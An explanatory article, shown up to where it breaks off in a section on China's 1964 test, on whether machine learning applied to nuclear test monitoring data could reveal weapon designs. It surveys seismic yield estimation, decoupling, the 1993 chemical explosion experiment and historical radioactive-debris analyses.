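# Could AI Work Out Nuclear Weapon Design from Explosion Data?

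## The dispute and the kinds of data involved

A nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground, the air and the sea, and it can release radioactive particles and gases that drift far from the site. Governments and an international organisation in Vienna run networks of instruments that record these traces, chiefly to detect nuclear weapon tests. Analysts increasingly read the records using machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns patterns from examples. For those concerned with the spread of nuclear weapons, this progress raises the question of whether enough of these records, analysed well enough, could reveal how the exploded device was built.

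Design information is knowledge of what a weapon is made of, how its parts are arranged and why that arrangement works. It goes well beyond yield, which is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as an equivalent mass of TNT. Records made far from an explosion can be used to estimate its yield. The disagreement is about whether they contain any information beyond that.

The argument for concern is that an explosion's effects depend on the device, so they should contain some trace of it, however faint. A single sensor captures little of that trace, but thousands of records from several kinds of instruments narrow down the cause much further, and machine learning is good at combining weak clues. Mathematicians call working back from an effect to its cause an inverse problem, and trained programs have already made progress on such problems in medical imaging and geophysics.

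Analysts also benefit from time, because governments cannot recall a record once it has been widely shared, and the methods of 2036 may find information in a file where those of 1996 found none. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear engineer uses machine learning on weapons testing images to understand fallout* describes a similar return to old material, in which the engineer Cody Lloyd teaches computers to interpret films of American tests from the 1950s. The testing state made those films itself, however, so the example shows that new methods can be applied to old records but has no bearing on what a distant sensor can pick up.

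The opposing argument is that information about the design is lost before the signal reaches the instruments. Rock, air and water blur the signal, and devices built quite differently can produce much the same one. If two designs lead to identical records, no analysis of those records can tell them apart, even with a faster computer or a larger archive of equally ambiguous records. States chose the treaty network's instruments to establish whether, where and how strongly something exploded, and on this view the data can show only that. An analyst who did extract some feature of a device would still not know why the design works, and would lack the nuclear material and practical experience to build one.

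The behaviour of at least one nuclear-armed state fits the second position. Russia revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023. In *CTBTO Head on Nuclear Test Ban in an "Era of Anxiety"*, Samir's September 2025 interview with Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, Floyd said that Russia had nevertheless completed the last of its 32 monitoring stations and kept sending data to Vienna. A government that thought such data revealed its warhead designs would presumably have switched the stations off. This is modest evidence, because a state that is not exploding anything reveals nothing by sharing its records, and because governments agreed on the network in the 1990s, before current methods of analysis existed.

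Floyd's own remarks on AI concern detection, meaning who decides that an event was a nuclear explosion. He told Samir that he saw prospects for "a huge amount of improvement" in analysis, but that human analysts would still make any final judgement. He repeated the point about human judgement when he opened his organisation's science conference that month, saying that its "final validators aren't machines", as Daily News Egypt's *Nuclear test ban body CTBTO opens major SnT conference with Hiroshima warning* reported. Neither remark addresses what the records reveal about a weapon's design, so neither supports either side of the argument. A study of AI at the organisation by Letivan and Kassima lists cyber attacks, geopolitical tension and AI bias among the significant threats, which are also mainly concerns about whether the system can do its job.

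### Four kinds of data

People can easily misunderstand one another here because "explosion data" can mean a tremor that a station recorded an ocean away or a measurement that the device's builders took beside it. An argument that holds for the distant tremor may fail for the close measurement.

| Kind of data | Who collects or writes it | How close to the device | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data | The treaty organisation and national agencies | Often hundreds or thousands of kilometres away | To find out whether, where and how strongly something exploded |
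| Inspectors' measurements | Inspection teams from other states or an international body | On the ground at a suspected test site, or near a warhead | To check that a state keeps a treaty |
| Diagnostic data | The state that carries out the test | At the device or close to it | To learn how the device performed |
| Design documents | The state's weapons laboratories | No distance, since they describe the device itself | To build, maintain or change the weapon |

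Verification data means anything used to check that a treaty is kept, including both monitoring data and inspectors' measurements. Some monitoring data comes from outside the international network. The United States Air Force, for example, runs a treaty-monitoring centre in Florida, the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC). Floyd visited it in October 2022 to discuss its partnership with the CTBTO (Romano, 2022, *CTBTO executive secretary visits AFTAC*). A state with its own sensors may therefore hold better records than the shared ones, so a judgement about the shared archive does not necessarily apply to the records of a large intelligence service.

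Inspectors' measurements complicate the flat claim that verification data contain no design information. In an on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty, an international team searches a suspected test area. This can happen only once the treaty is in force, so there have been only rehearsals so far. In Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), an interview from mid-November, Floyd described the rehearsal then under way in Namibia. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were taking part. The organisers had planted simulated evidence in the landscape, without using nuclear material, and one group played the inspectors while another played the inspected state. Inspectors who check cuts in nuclear arsenals may get much closer to a weapon, perhaps within reach of an intact warhead, and states accept such visits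 only with strict limits on what the instruments may show. Those limits imply that the measurements could reveal something worth protecting. It is therefore much safer to say that data contain no design information when they come from a seismic station in another country than when they come from a detector in the same room as a warhead.

Diagnostic data are far richer, because the people who place the instruments already know the design and can measure exactly what they want to understand. The United States has the largest stock, having conducted 1,030 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025). After it stopped testing in 1992, it built up computer simulation to fill the gap. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (2023) presents AI as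 a next step in that work. A weapons laboratory that uses AI to learn more from its old tests has close-range measurements and the blueprints to compare them with. An outsider with seismic records has neither, so the laboratory's success is poor evidence that the outsider would succeed.

Design documents contain design information explicitly, so nobody needs to infer it. United States law classes them as Restricted Data, the category for information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. The fear is that AI could recover some useful part of their contents from monitoring data.

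### The treaty and its sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. President Bill Clinton signed it for the United States on 24 September 1996 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). It now has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, the latter figure according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The treaty is not in force, and so does not yet fully bind any state, because all 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The CTBTO in Vienna is therefore formally a preparatory commission, which is building the treaty's verification system and already runs most of it.

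The core of that system is the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. Floyd (2025) reports in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that 307 of them had been certified. The facilities are in more than 90 countries, according to Floyd (2026) in *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future*. The network can detect explosions down to a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly three per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's. Below that level the organisation is "way less confident", Floyd said in April 2026, as reported by Rudaw. All signatory states receive the data. Tsunami warning centres use them daily, and researchers with a valid scientific need can apply for access, according to Floyd in Akhmetkali's *Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States*.

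The IMS uses four sensing technologies. Seismic stations record vibrations in the Earth's crust, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect pressure waves in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Only these stations can collect material from an explosion, so they are the most obvious place to look for traces of the device. Most of the network's work is more routine. When rumours of an Iranian nuclear test spread on social media after two small earth tremors in October 2024, the CTBTO used data from 40 stations to show that there had been no such explosion.

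### The testing dispute of 2025 and 2026

For most of the treaty's existence, the question about design had little practical importance because hardly anyone was testing. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. On 29 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He made the announcement about an hour before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, according to Axios' *U.S. will start testing nuclear bombs after three-decade hiatus, Trump says* (2025).

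What he meant was unclear from the start. The order went to the Department of War, but *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, and does so constantly by many methods. Some people expected explosive tests to resume, while others thought the president meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems. CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing* notes that four days after the announcement, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States did not intend to conduct nuclear explosive tests. The country keeps the ability to resume testing in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), but Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, estimated that a contained underground test would take at least 36 months to prepare.

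In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's former test site. The CTBTO quickly replied that its network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The finding is evidence against the accusation but does not disprove it, because the same statement gives the network's detection threshold as 500 tonnes. The reported yields were in the hundreds of tonnes, and an explosion at the lower end of that range could have escaped detection.

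Kimball reached a similar view in October 2026, in remarks published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). He called the data from the IMS and other civilian seismic networks inconclusive, and said that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations of very small tests by China or Russia. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that both countries deny the accusations. On-site inspections might settle such a case, but they cannot take place until the treaty is in force.

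In the autumn of 2026, no state was openly violating the ban. Trump's threat to resume testing still stood but had not led to an explosion, and Russia had made a similar threat late in 2025. The United States had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a "decoupled" nuclear test, one in an underground space that muffles the shock. According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the aim was to get better at detecting the sort of testing that the United States suspects China of. In mid-November, Floyd was still expressing alarm about governments that consider a return to testing.

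A dispute over explosions too small to identify gives everyone a reason to want more sensitive instruments and better software. The CTBTO was already moving in that direction. Its 2025 science conference programme included a keynote on how machine learning could improve the detection, location and analysis of test signals in all four data streams (CTBTO, 2025). A panel at the same conference discussed how to build such methods into the organisation's own software (CTBTO, 2025). Each improvement makes monitoring data more informative about small and ambiguous events, so anyone who worries about leaks of design information can fairly ask how much the data could eventually reveal.

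The worry also depends on a plentiful supply of explosions to learn from, which so far does not exist. A program that only has to recognise an explosion can train on the many available earthquakes, mine blasts and simulated signals. But to learn how differences in design affect the records, a program would need data from nuclear explosions of known design. The IMS has recorded six declared nuclear tests this century, all by North Korea, which keeps its designs secret. If the large nuclear powers resumed testing, the archive would grow, but the designs would presumably stay secret.

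## What seismic and sound waves reveal about an explosion

A nuclear device releases almost all of its energy within about a millionth of a second. A distant seismic station records the resulting ground motion for minutes and usually can't detect variations shorter than about a tenth of a second. Any faster process inside the device can show up in the record only through its effect on something much slower.

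The signal loses detail at nearly every step from explosion to analysis, and specialists study those steps separately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Monitoring Nuclear Testing is Getting Easier* describes a 2017 review from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory. The review divides the research into how explosions generate signals, how the signals travel, how sensors record them and how analysts process the recordings.

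### From the device to the record

An underground explosion vaporises and melts the nearest rock and sends out a shock wave that crushes the rock beyond it. The shock weakens as it spreads, until the rock no longer breaks but only springs back, and an ordinary elastic wave travels on outwards. Seismologists call this transfer of energy into the surroundings coupling. In small nuclear tests in Nevada, the rock typically failed out to between 50 and 150 metres, according to the Department of Energy's *The Non-Proliferation Experiment* (1994), a collection of early results from a large test explosion. Only a tiny fraction of the energy goes into seismic waves, which are produced by the outward push of a large ball of damaged rock.

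The standard mathematical model of such a source, the Mueller-Murphy model published in 1971, needs only the yield, the depth and the type of rock, and no details of the device's design. *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests* (Voytan, Lay and colleagues, 2019) used it to model all six North Korean explosions, then compared recordings of different tests at the same station, which cancels out the effects of the waves' path. The model matched the differences between tests very well from 0.5 to 5 hertz (cycles per second). The remaining mismatch could still include some small effect of the design, but to detect it an analyst would have to separate it from the effects of rock that no outsider has measured.

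Travel through the Earth then strips out the fast variations. In the formula that Voytan and colleagues used, absorption multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by

e^(−π f t*)

where t* measures the absorption along the path. They took an average value of 0.78 seconds. At 1 hertz this leaves about 9 per cent of the amplitude. At 4 hertz it leaves roughly one part in 18,000, and at 10 hertz one part in 44 billion. The 2017 test was by far the largest of the six, yet at 5,500 kilometres its first swing above 4 hertz moved the ground by less than three millionths of a millimetre on average.

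If 10,000 equally good stations recorded the same explosion, averaging their records could cut random noise by a factor of about 100. With absorption this steep, that would extend the usable range of frequencies by less than 2 hertz. This figure is only a rough guide, because paths vary a good deal and nearby stations lose much less than distant ones. Even so, adding more sensors of the same kind at the same distance would not let an analyst resolve detail anywhere near as short as a millionth of a second.

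Background noise at a seismic station limits what it can measure. In *The Non-Proliferation Experiment recorded at the Pinedale Seismic Research Facility*, Carr studied recordings made in Wyoming of an explosion about 840 kilometres away in Nevada. The first wave to arrive was much stronger than the noise between 0.6 and 3.2 hertz, but fell to the noise level at 9.5 hertz. An estimate of the direction to the explosion from one instrument was off by almost 19 degrees.

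Water and air affect the sound of an explosion differently. Water carries sound very well, so hydroacoustic stations can detect even small explosions across an ocean. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) lists seismic waves as another way to monitor underwater explosions. An underwater explosion also creates a gas bubble that swells and collapses, and the interval between its pulses depends on the energy released and the depth. In the air, infrasound passes through winds and layers of warm and cold air that change from day to day, so two identical explosions can leave quite different records.

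### From the record to a yield

Analysis starts with software that picks out waves that stand out from the noise at each station, then looks for groups of arrivals that a single event could have caused. The differences in arrival time between stations give the event's location. Seismologists know the positions of the six North Korean tests relative to one another to within a few hundred metres, but they needed satellite images and the layout of the tunnels to place the whole group on the map. Weak events are much harder to analyse. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) describes small tremors near the same site, years after the last test, that only two IMS stations could detect.

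Analysts can distinguish explosions from earthquakes because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another. An earthquake therefore tends to produce stronger surface waves, relative to the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, than an explosion does. This difference does not show that an explosion was nuclear, so analysts usually look for radioactive traces to confirm that.

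The yield comes from the magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of the waves. The usual relation is

m = a + b log10(Y)

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons, or thousands of tonnes of TNT. The constant b describes how quickly magnitude grows with yield, and a adjusts for the conditions at the test site. Rearranged, it gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

For example, the CTBTO gave North Korea's test of 3 September 2017 a magnitude of 6.1. Seismologists have long used a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. With those values, (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, which gives a yield of 10 to the power of 2.2, or about 158 kilotons.

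Small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. An error of 0.2 changes the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, so the 158-kiloton estimate could be as low as 86 or as high as 293. Errors of that size are realistic, since the United States Geological Survey (USGS) measured the same test at 6.3. Rounding also matters, because the CTBTO's figure to two decimal places was 6.07, which lowers the estimate to 145 kilotons.

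The choice of constants matters just as much. North Korea has never published a measured yield that would determine them for its own site, so analysts have to borrow them from other sites. *Drums in the Deep*, by Taylor, explains that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological organisation, uses a constant of 4.3 from Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Chinese seismologists used 4.25, also from Novaya Zemlya, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013). Voytan and colleagues derived a relation for North Korea itself, but they used their own modelled yields and fitted it to the USGS magnitudes.

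| Calibration | a | b | Magnitude of the 2017 test | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.1 | 158 |
| Novaya Zemlya, NORSAR's version | 4.30 | 0.75 | 6.1 | 251 |
| Novaya Zemlya, Chinese version | 4.25 | 0.75 | 6.1 | 293 |
| North Korea, from modelled yields | 4.13 | 0.90 | 6.3 | 258 |

Published estimates for this explosion range from 30 to 300 kilotons. American intelligence put it at 140, according to Defense One's *North Korea's Nuclear Bomb Is Much Bigger than Previously Thought* (2019), while Voytan and colleagues preferred 250. The estimates differ even though the public archive that Voytan's team used contained recordings from more than 2,500 stations. Those recordings helped establish how much larger one test was than another, but they could not provide the measured yield needed to convert those relative sizes into kilotons. The CTBTO does not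 issue its own yield estimates, and Taylor notes that under its mandate it treats all nuclear explosions as equally serious.

An explosion's yield gives some evidence about the type of weapon. The 2017 explosion was about ten times as powerful as North Korea's earlier tests, which Taylor thinks lends credence to the country's claim of a two-stage thermonuclear device. But quite different weapons can have the same yield. The United States got about 500 kilotons from a pure fission bomb in 1952, so a yield of 250 kilotons makes North Korea's claim more believable but does not prove it. The yield also does not show how such a device might be arranged.

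### Depth and geology

A deeper explosion has more rock pressing in on it, which reduces the motion it causes. A large explosion far down can therefore produce the same waves as a smaller one nearer the surface. Two Chinese researchers, Zhang and Wen, proposed a relation in 2013 that takes this into account, which Taylor gives as

m = 1.0125 log10(Y) − 0.7875 log10(d) + 5.887

where d is the depth in metres. Published depths for the 2017 test range from 450 to 800 metres. At magnitude 6.1, the shallower figure gives about 188 kilotons and the deeper one 294. Analysts can narrow the range with maps of the mountain and its tunnels, as Voytan and colleagues did. When they let the program search freely for both yield and depth, the data often fitted two or more combinations almost equally well.

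Geology causes errors of a similar size. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hotter than the mantle beneath Semipalatinsk and absorbs more of the vibration, so the Nevada formula overestimates the yield of Soviet tests there. This mattered during the Cold War because a treaty signed in 1974 limited tests to 150 kilotons and each side suspected the other of cheating. In 1988 the two countries sent scientists to each other's test sites to calibrate the formulas, largely because distant records were not enough to determine the yield. The treaty came into force in 1990.

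### Imitating a nuclear test with chemical explosives

On 22 September 1993, the US Department of Energy set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to find out how its signals differed from those of a nuclear test. The Non-Proliferation Experiment used 1.29 million kilograms of a commercial blasting agent, mostly ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, with an energy of about one kiloton. Workers pumped it into a chamber 15 metres across, 390 metres beneath a mesa. The site was chosen because several nuclear tests of comparable energy had taken place within 500 metres, in the same rock, so differences in geology and the waves' path could not confuse the comparison.

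Researchers placed instruments inside the explosive. About 50 gauges measured the shock wave in the rock, more than 60 stations covered the surface of the mesa, and some 400 portable stations recorded the seismic waves across the western United States. Other teams measured electromagnetic pulses, sound and escaping gas. According to the Department of Energy, over 90 per cent of the systems produced useful data.

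The chemical explosion shook the ground harder than a nuclear one of equal energy would have. The network that had estimated the yields of American tests for more than 30 years measured the explosion's nuclear-equivalent yield as 1.6 kilotons, with a standard deviation of 16 per cent. Walter, Patton and Mayeda, in *Regional seismic observations of the Non-Proliferation Experiment at the Livermore NTS Network*, calculated 2.2 to 2.3 kilotons from a different set of stations. An analyst who mistook the explosion for a nuclear test would have overestimated its energy and had no obvious reason to suspect the mistake.

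That is because the waves were otherwise so similar. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory scaled the records to the same strength and found their frequency content "almost indistinguishable". At Pinedale in Wyoming, Carr used several standard measures to compare the chemical explosion with 14 nuclear tests and a set of earthquakes. Every measure that separated nuclear tests from earthquakes placed the chemical explosion among the nuclear tests. However, most of the measures could no longer separate the two groups once Carr added earthquakes from other parts of the western United States, so they were not especially powerful.

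Possible differences appeared at the edges of the frequency range, but they were inconsistent. Gauges about 200 metres from the charge recorded relatively more high-frequency energy from nuclear tests. Using more distant stations, Walter and colleagues found that the chemical explosion had the most energy above 5 hertz. They noted that the nuclear tests also differed from one another, so the gap might be unrelated to the type of explosive. They concluded that seismologists may be unable to identify a contained chemical explosion as non-nuclear if it goes off all at once.

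Ordinary mining blasts are easier to recognise only because miners usually fire many small charges in sequence, close to the surface, to break rock. A single large, deep charge would not produce that pattern.

The chemical and nuclear explosions differed more clearly in electromagnetic measurements taken close by, where their signals began at different times and rose at different rates. Using this difference would require instruments at the site.

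This is probably the most informative seismic experiment on the question of design. More than a thousand tonnes of blasting agent in a room-sized chamber has almost nothing in common with a nuclear device except that it releases energy quickly. If recordings from regional stations don't reliably distinguish the two, they are unlikely to distinguish two nuclear devices of equal yield. However, the evidence comes from a single explosion in one type of rock, and the researchers compared fairly few features. A modern program might find a difference that they missed, but with only one chemical explosion of this kind to learn from, it would be hard to show that the explosive caused it.

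### Cavities and the events of June 2020

Setting off a device in a large underground chamber, known as decoupling, also weakens the signal. The air gap around the device reduces the pressure on the walls, so less of the energy turns into seismic waves. Magnitude alone therefore can't determine yield, because the same small tremor could come from a small explosion in close contact with the rock or a much larger one in a cavity.

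American officials accuse China of using this method at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that their evidence includes a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at an IMS station in Kazakhstan. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that it was very unlikely to be "anything but an explosion, a singular explosion". He said the data matched neither an earthquake nor mining blasts, according to RBC-Ukraine.

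The CTBTO at first reported nothing consistent with a nuclear test. In a second statement, on 17 February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) said that its stations had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. Both were far below the level at which it can identify a nuclear test, and it could not assess their cause with confidence "with this data alone". The two statements are compatible because a network can detect a tremor without recording enough data to identify its cause.

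The estimated positions of the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, and Rusten places both more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the former test site. These positions fit poorly with a single explosion at Lop Nur, although estimates for such weak events can be quite inaccurate.

The yield is also unclear. The Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tonnes of TNT for magnitude 2.75, far less than the hundreds of tonnes in the American allegation. The formula comes from far larger explosions and may not hold at this level, but the gap is still very large. Decoupling could explain it if there was a suitable cavity, though the seismic record does not show whether there was one. Governments still disagree about whether this was a nuclear explosion at all, so the record offers no realistic starting point for working out a design.

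The American tunnel explosion of 2026 was an attempt to reduce this uncertainty. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons laboratories, set off the chemical charge on 30 September in P Tunnel at the Nevada site. According to NNSA (2026), researchers added radioactive tracers and recorded the result with seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, gas samplers and weather instruments. They will use the data to check their physical models and refine detection algorithms. The announcement contains no findings because it was published on the day of the explosion. It also doesn't give the size of the charge.

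It was the latest of several such explosions. *New Nevada experiments aim to improve monitoring of nuclear explosions* (2024) describes one in the same tunnel in October 2023, and another followed in May 2024. The 1993 experiment found that chemical and nuclear explosions produce much the same waves, and without that similarity these chemical explosions would not be useful for training a nuclear detector.

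### What machine learning does with the waveforms

The best-known program for this work is NET-VISA, which researchers developed for the treaty network. It searches for the set of events that best explains the arrivals detected at each station, using the probabilities that an event happens in a given region, that a station misses it, and that noise produces a false arrival. It then lists each event's time, place and magnitude. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than the IMS's previous system and located events more accurately.

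Another approach compares new recordings with a library of old ones. It can detect very faint repeats of a known event, but it works badly where no earlier events have been recorded. That is a serious weakness for a network that has to detect a test at a new site.

Mark Hoggard of the Australian National University and colleagues built a statistical model that distinguishes explosions from earthquakes by how the rock deformed at the source. They compared 140 known American explosions with 1,149 earthquakes, and the model raised the success rate in identifying the explosions from 82 to 99 per cent, according to SciTechDaily's *The End of Nuclear Secrecy* (2024). The model also correctly identified all six North Korean tests, including the 2017 one, which several existing methods had failed to classify as an explosion. Hoggard considers the method fast enough for near real-time use.

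The 99 per cent figure applies to past explosions with good records, mostly from Nevada, and may not hold for events as faint as those of June 2020. Earthquakes are also so common that even a low false alarm rate would leave analysts with many events to check. More importantly for the question of design, the model only distinguishes explosions from earthquakes. It would presumably have put the 1993 chemical charge in the same category as a nuclear test, which would be correct because both are explosions.

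The newer neural networks have similar targets. In *ML, DL and HPC*, a keynote at the CTBTO's science conference, Burnaev (2025) described networks that turn an infrasound recording into an estimated location and a set of probabilities for the type of source. In the example on the slides, a signal is 70 per cent likely to come from a volcano and 20 per cent likely to come from an explosion. Burnaev's more ambitious goal was a model that would combine every kind of sensor to estimate a source's position and the original signal it gave off. That would undo some of the blurring that occurs as the signal travels to the station. For an underground test, however, the original seismic signal is the push of the damaged rock on the rock around it, so even a perfect reconstruction would only describe what happens outside the crushed zone.

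## What radioactive debris has revealed

A filter that catches radioactive debris holds some of the device itself, whereas a seismic station records how the rock around an explosion moved. A nuclear explosion vaporises the weapon, and the vapour mixes with air, soil or rock and cools into fine particles. These contain unreacted nuclear fuel, the products of fuel that reacted, and other parts of the device that the explosion made radioactive. This material becomes more dilute as it travels, but the uranium in it is still uranium after 5,000 kilometres. Debris is therefore the strongest evidence for the worry that records made far away could reveal how a weapon was built.

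With a good sample, analysts can tell whether a bomb used uranium or plutonium, and whether all its energy came from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, or some came from fusion, the joining of light ones. According to History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name*, they can also judge whether the two reactions began near each other or apart. Distant seismic records provide no comparable information about the device's layout. But the explosion destroys that layout, so analysts must infer it from the mixture that remains, and different arrangements might leave similar mixtures.

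Whether such a sample exists depends largely on where the explosion took place. An open-air test throws particles high into the atmosphere, where aircraft can collect them thousands of kilometres away. A well-sealed test deep underground traps nearly all of them in molten rock. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to test only underground, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in October 1980.

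Open-air tests had taught the United States a good deal about Soviet progress. Once the 1963 treaty moved testing underground, "that source of knowledge dried up completely", wrote Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed hardest for an American hydrogen bomb. He came to see this loss as a missed argument against the treaty. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) quote him in *The H-Bomb* and add that fallout can reveal each side's secrets to the other.

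### Gas from underground tests

Xenon, a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything, is the material most likely to escape from an underground test. It can seep through cracks in the rock that hold back particles, or come out when someone reopens a tunnel. The plan for the IMS includes 80 radionuclide stations, half of them with equipment to measure xenon.

The gas may reach a station days or weeks after the explosion. By then the wind has spread it thinly, and much of its radioactivity has gone. The kinds of radioactive xenon that the stations look for lose half their atoms in anything from about nine hours to twelve days. For a kind that halves every five days, the fraction left after t days is

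2^(−t/5)

After 55 days, about one part in 2,000 remains. The shortest-lived isotopes have vanished by then, so analysts can no longer learn anything by comparing them with the others. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release the same gas, so analysts also have to use weather records to work out where a sample of air came from.

Results from North Korea's tests have been uneven. About two weeks after the first test, in October 2006, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, more than 7,000 kilometres from the test site, picked up a slight excess of xenon. Analysts had to rule out a Canadian medical-isotope plant before they could link the gas to the explosion. The monitoring network detected no xenon from the larger 2009 test. In April 2013, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected the gas 55 days after that year's test. Its composition was consistent with fission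 on about the date of the test, but the CTBTO said it was detected too late to show whether the device had used uranium or plutonium. After the 2017 test, South Korea's nuclear safety commission reported traces of xenon but could not say whether they came from a hydrogen bomb, as North Korea claimed.

Xenon detected at a distance has therefore helped confirm that an explosion already located by seismologists was nuclear. It has not shown even which metal was in the device's core, partly because the xenon comes from fission and so carries little trace of the weapon's other parts, even when fresh.

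Samples are more useful when they are taken sooner after a test and closer to it. About a week after the 2006 test, American officials told reporters that air collected by aircraft pointed to a plutonium device, but they did not publish the analysis. Inspectors on the ground could in principle collect even fresher gas, but the treaty limits what they may measure. Machine learning may help to distinguish a faint xenon signal from the background, but it can't detect xenon that has already decayed.

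### Soviet tests in 1949 and 1953

On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. The Soviet Union had secretly exploded its first nuclear device five days earlier. Burr (2009) recounts that the Air Force's detection office, the forerunner of AFTAC, had already dealt with 111 alerts, all with natural causes. On 9 September, the head of the CIA told President Harry Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, in a report later published by Foreign Policy. CIA analysts still expected the first Soviet bomb in mid-1953, and they repeated that estimate in a paper three days before Truman announced the test.

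Tracerlab, a private company working for the Air Force, did much of the analysis of the debris, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos checked it using a separate sample. The British sent aircraft to meet the same air mass as it passed north of Scotland. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996), a first-hand account, describes how the US Navy found traces in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. The Air Force office concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August, and also identified another material in the device.

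Vannevar Bush, who led the expert panel that reviewed the findings, testified in 1954 that the panel had obtained "a considerable amount of evidence as to the type of bomb" and how its makers had built it. This is strong evidence that debris can contain design information, but the experts were unusually well placed to recognise it. The United States had been exploding plutonium bombs since 1945 and had collected samples after its own tests. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that the Soviet device was a copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, so American chemists were studying debris from a design close to their own country's. Britain also had a weapons programme, although it did not test a bomb until 1952.

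The debris did not show how the Soviet Union had built a bomb so soon. At a congressional hearing that October, a senator asked why Soviet scientists would have found the best method without help. Part of the answer came a few months later, when the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets to Moscow while working at Los Alamos.

American analysts learned more from the Soviet test of August 1953, which Moscow described as a hydrogen bomb. A panel of the physicists Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi, Richard Garwin and Lothar Nordheim studied the results from the debris. Much of their report remains secret, but the released parts show that they identified the fuel as highly enriched uranium and found that a substantial fusion reaction had taken place. They also estimated the amount of uranium and speculated about the shape of the device. They concluded that fusion had supplied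 at most a fifth of the energy, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014). This agrees well with Wellerstein and Geist's figure of around 20 per cent.

The panel correctly concluded that the device was not a "true" hydrogen bomb of the kind the United States had tested in 1952. It was less reliable in judging the design's potential, as Bethe and his colleagues thought that weapons of this type would be hard to make much more powerful. Soviet designers were planning a version in the megaton range, and by August 1955 they had one ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. They never exploded it because a better design replaced it.

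Wellerstein and Geist suggest that the panel may have got the inside of the device wrong, though nobody can check this while the analysis and the design remain secret. Another possible explanation is that the panel relied on American studies of a similar concept from 1946, which may have differed from the Soviet one in important ways. If so, the experts' knowledge of their own designs helped them interpret the debris but also misled them. The 1953 analysis is probably the closest that outsiders are publicly known to have come to describing an unfamiliar weapon from its debris, and they still had to guess at the arrangement.

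### China's uranium device of 1964

Before China's first test, American intelligence had good reasons to expect a plutonium bomb. Every previous nuclear power had started with plutonium, and aerial photographs had shown a Chinese reactor that looked capable of producing it. The expected test date was partly based on that assumption. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a memorandum in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, estimated that China would first have enough plutonium around mid-1965. An official estimate in August 1964 therefore judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year.

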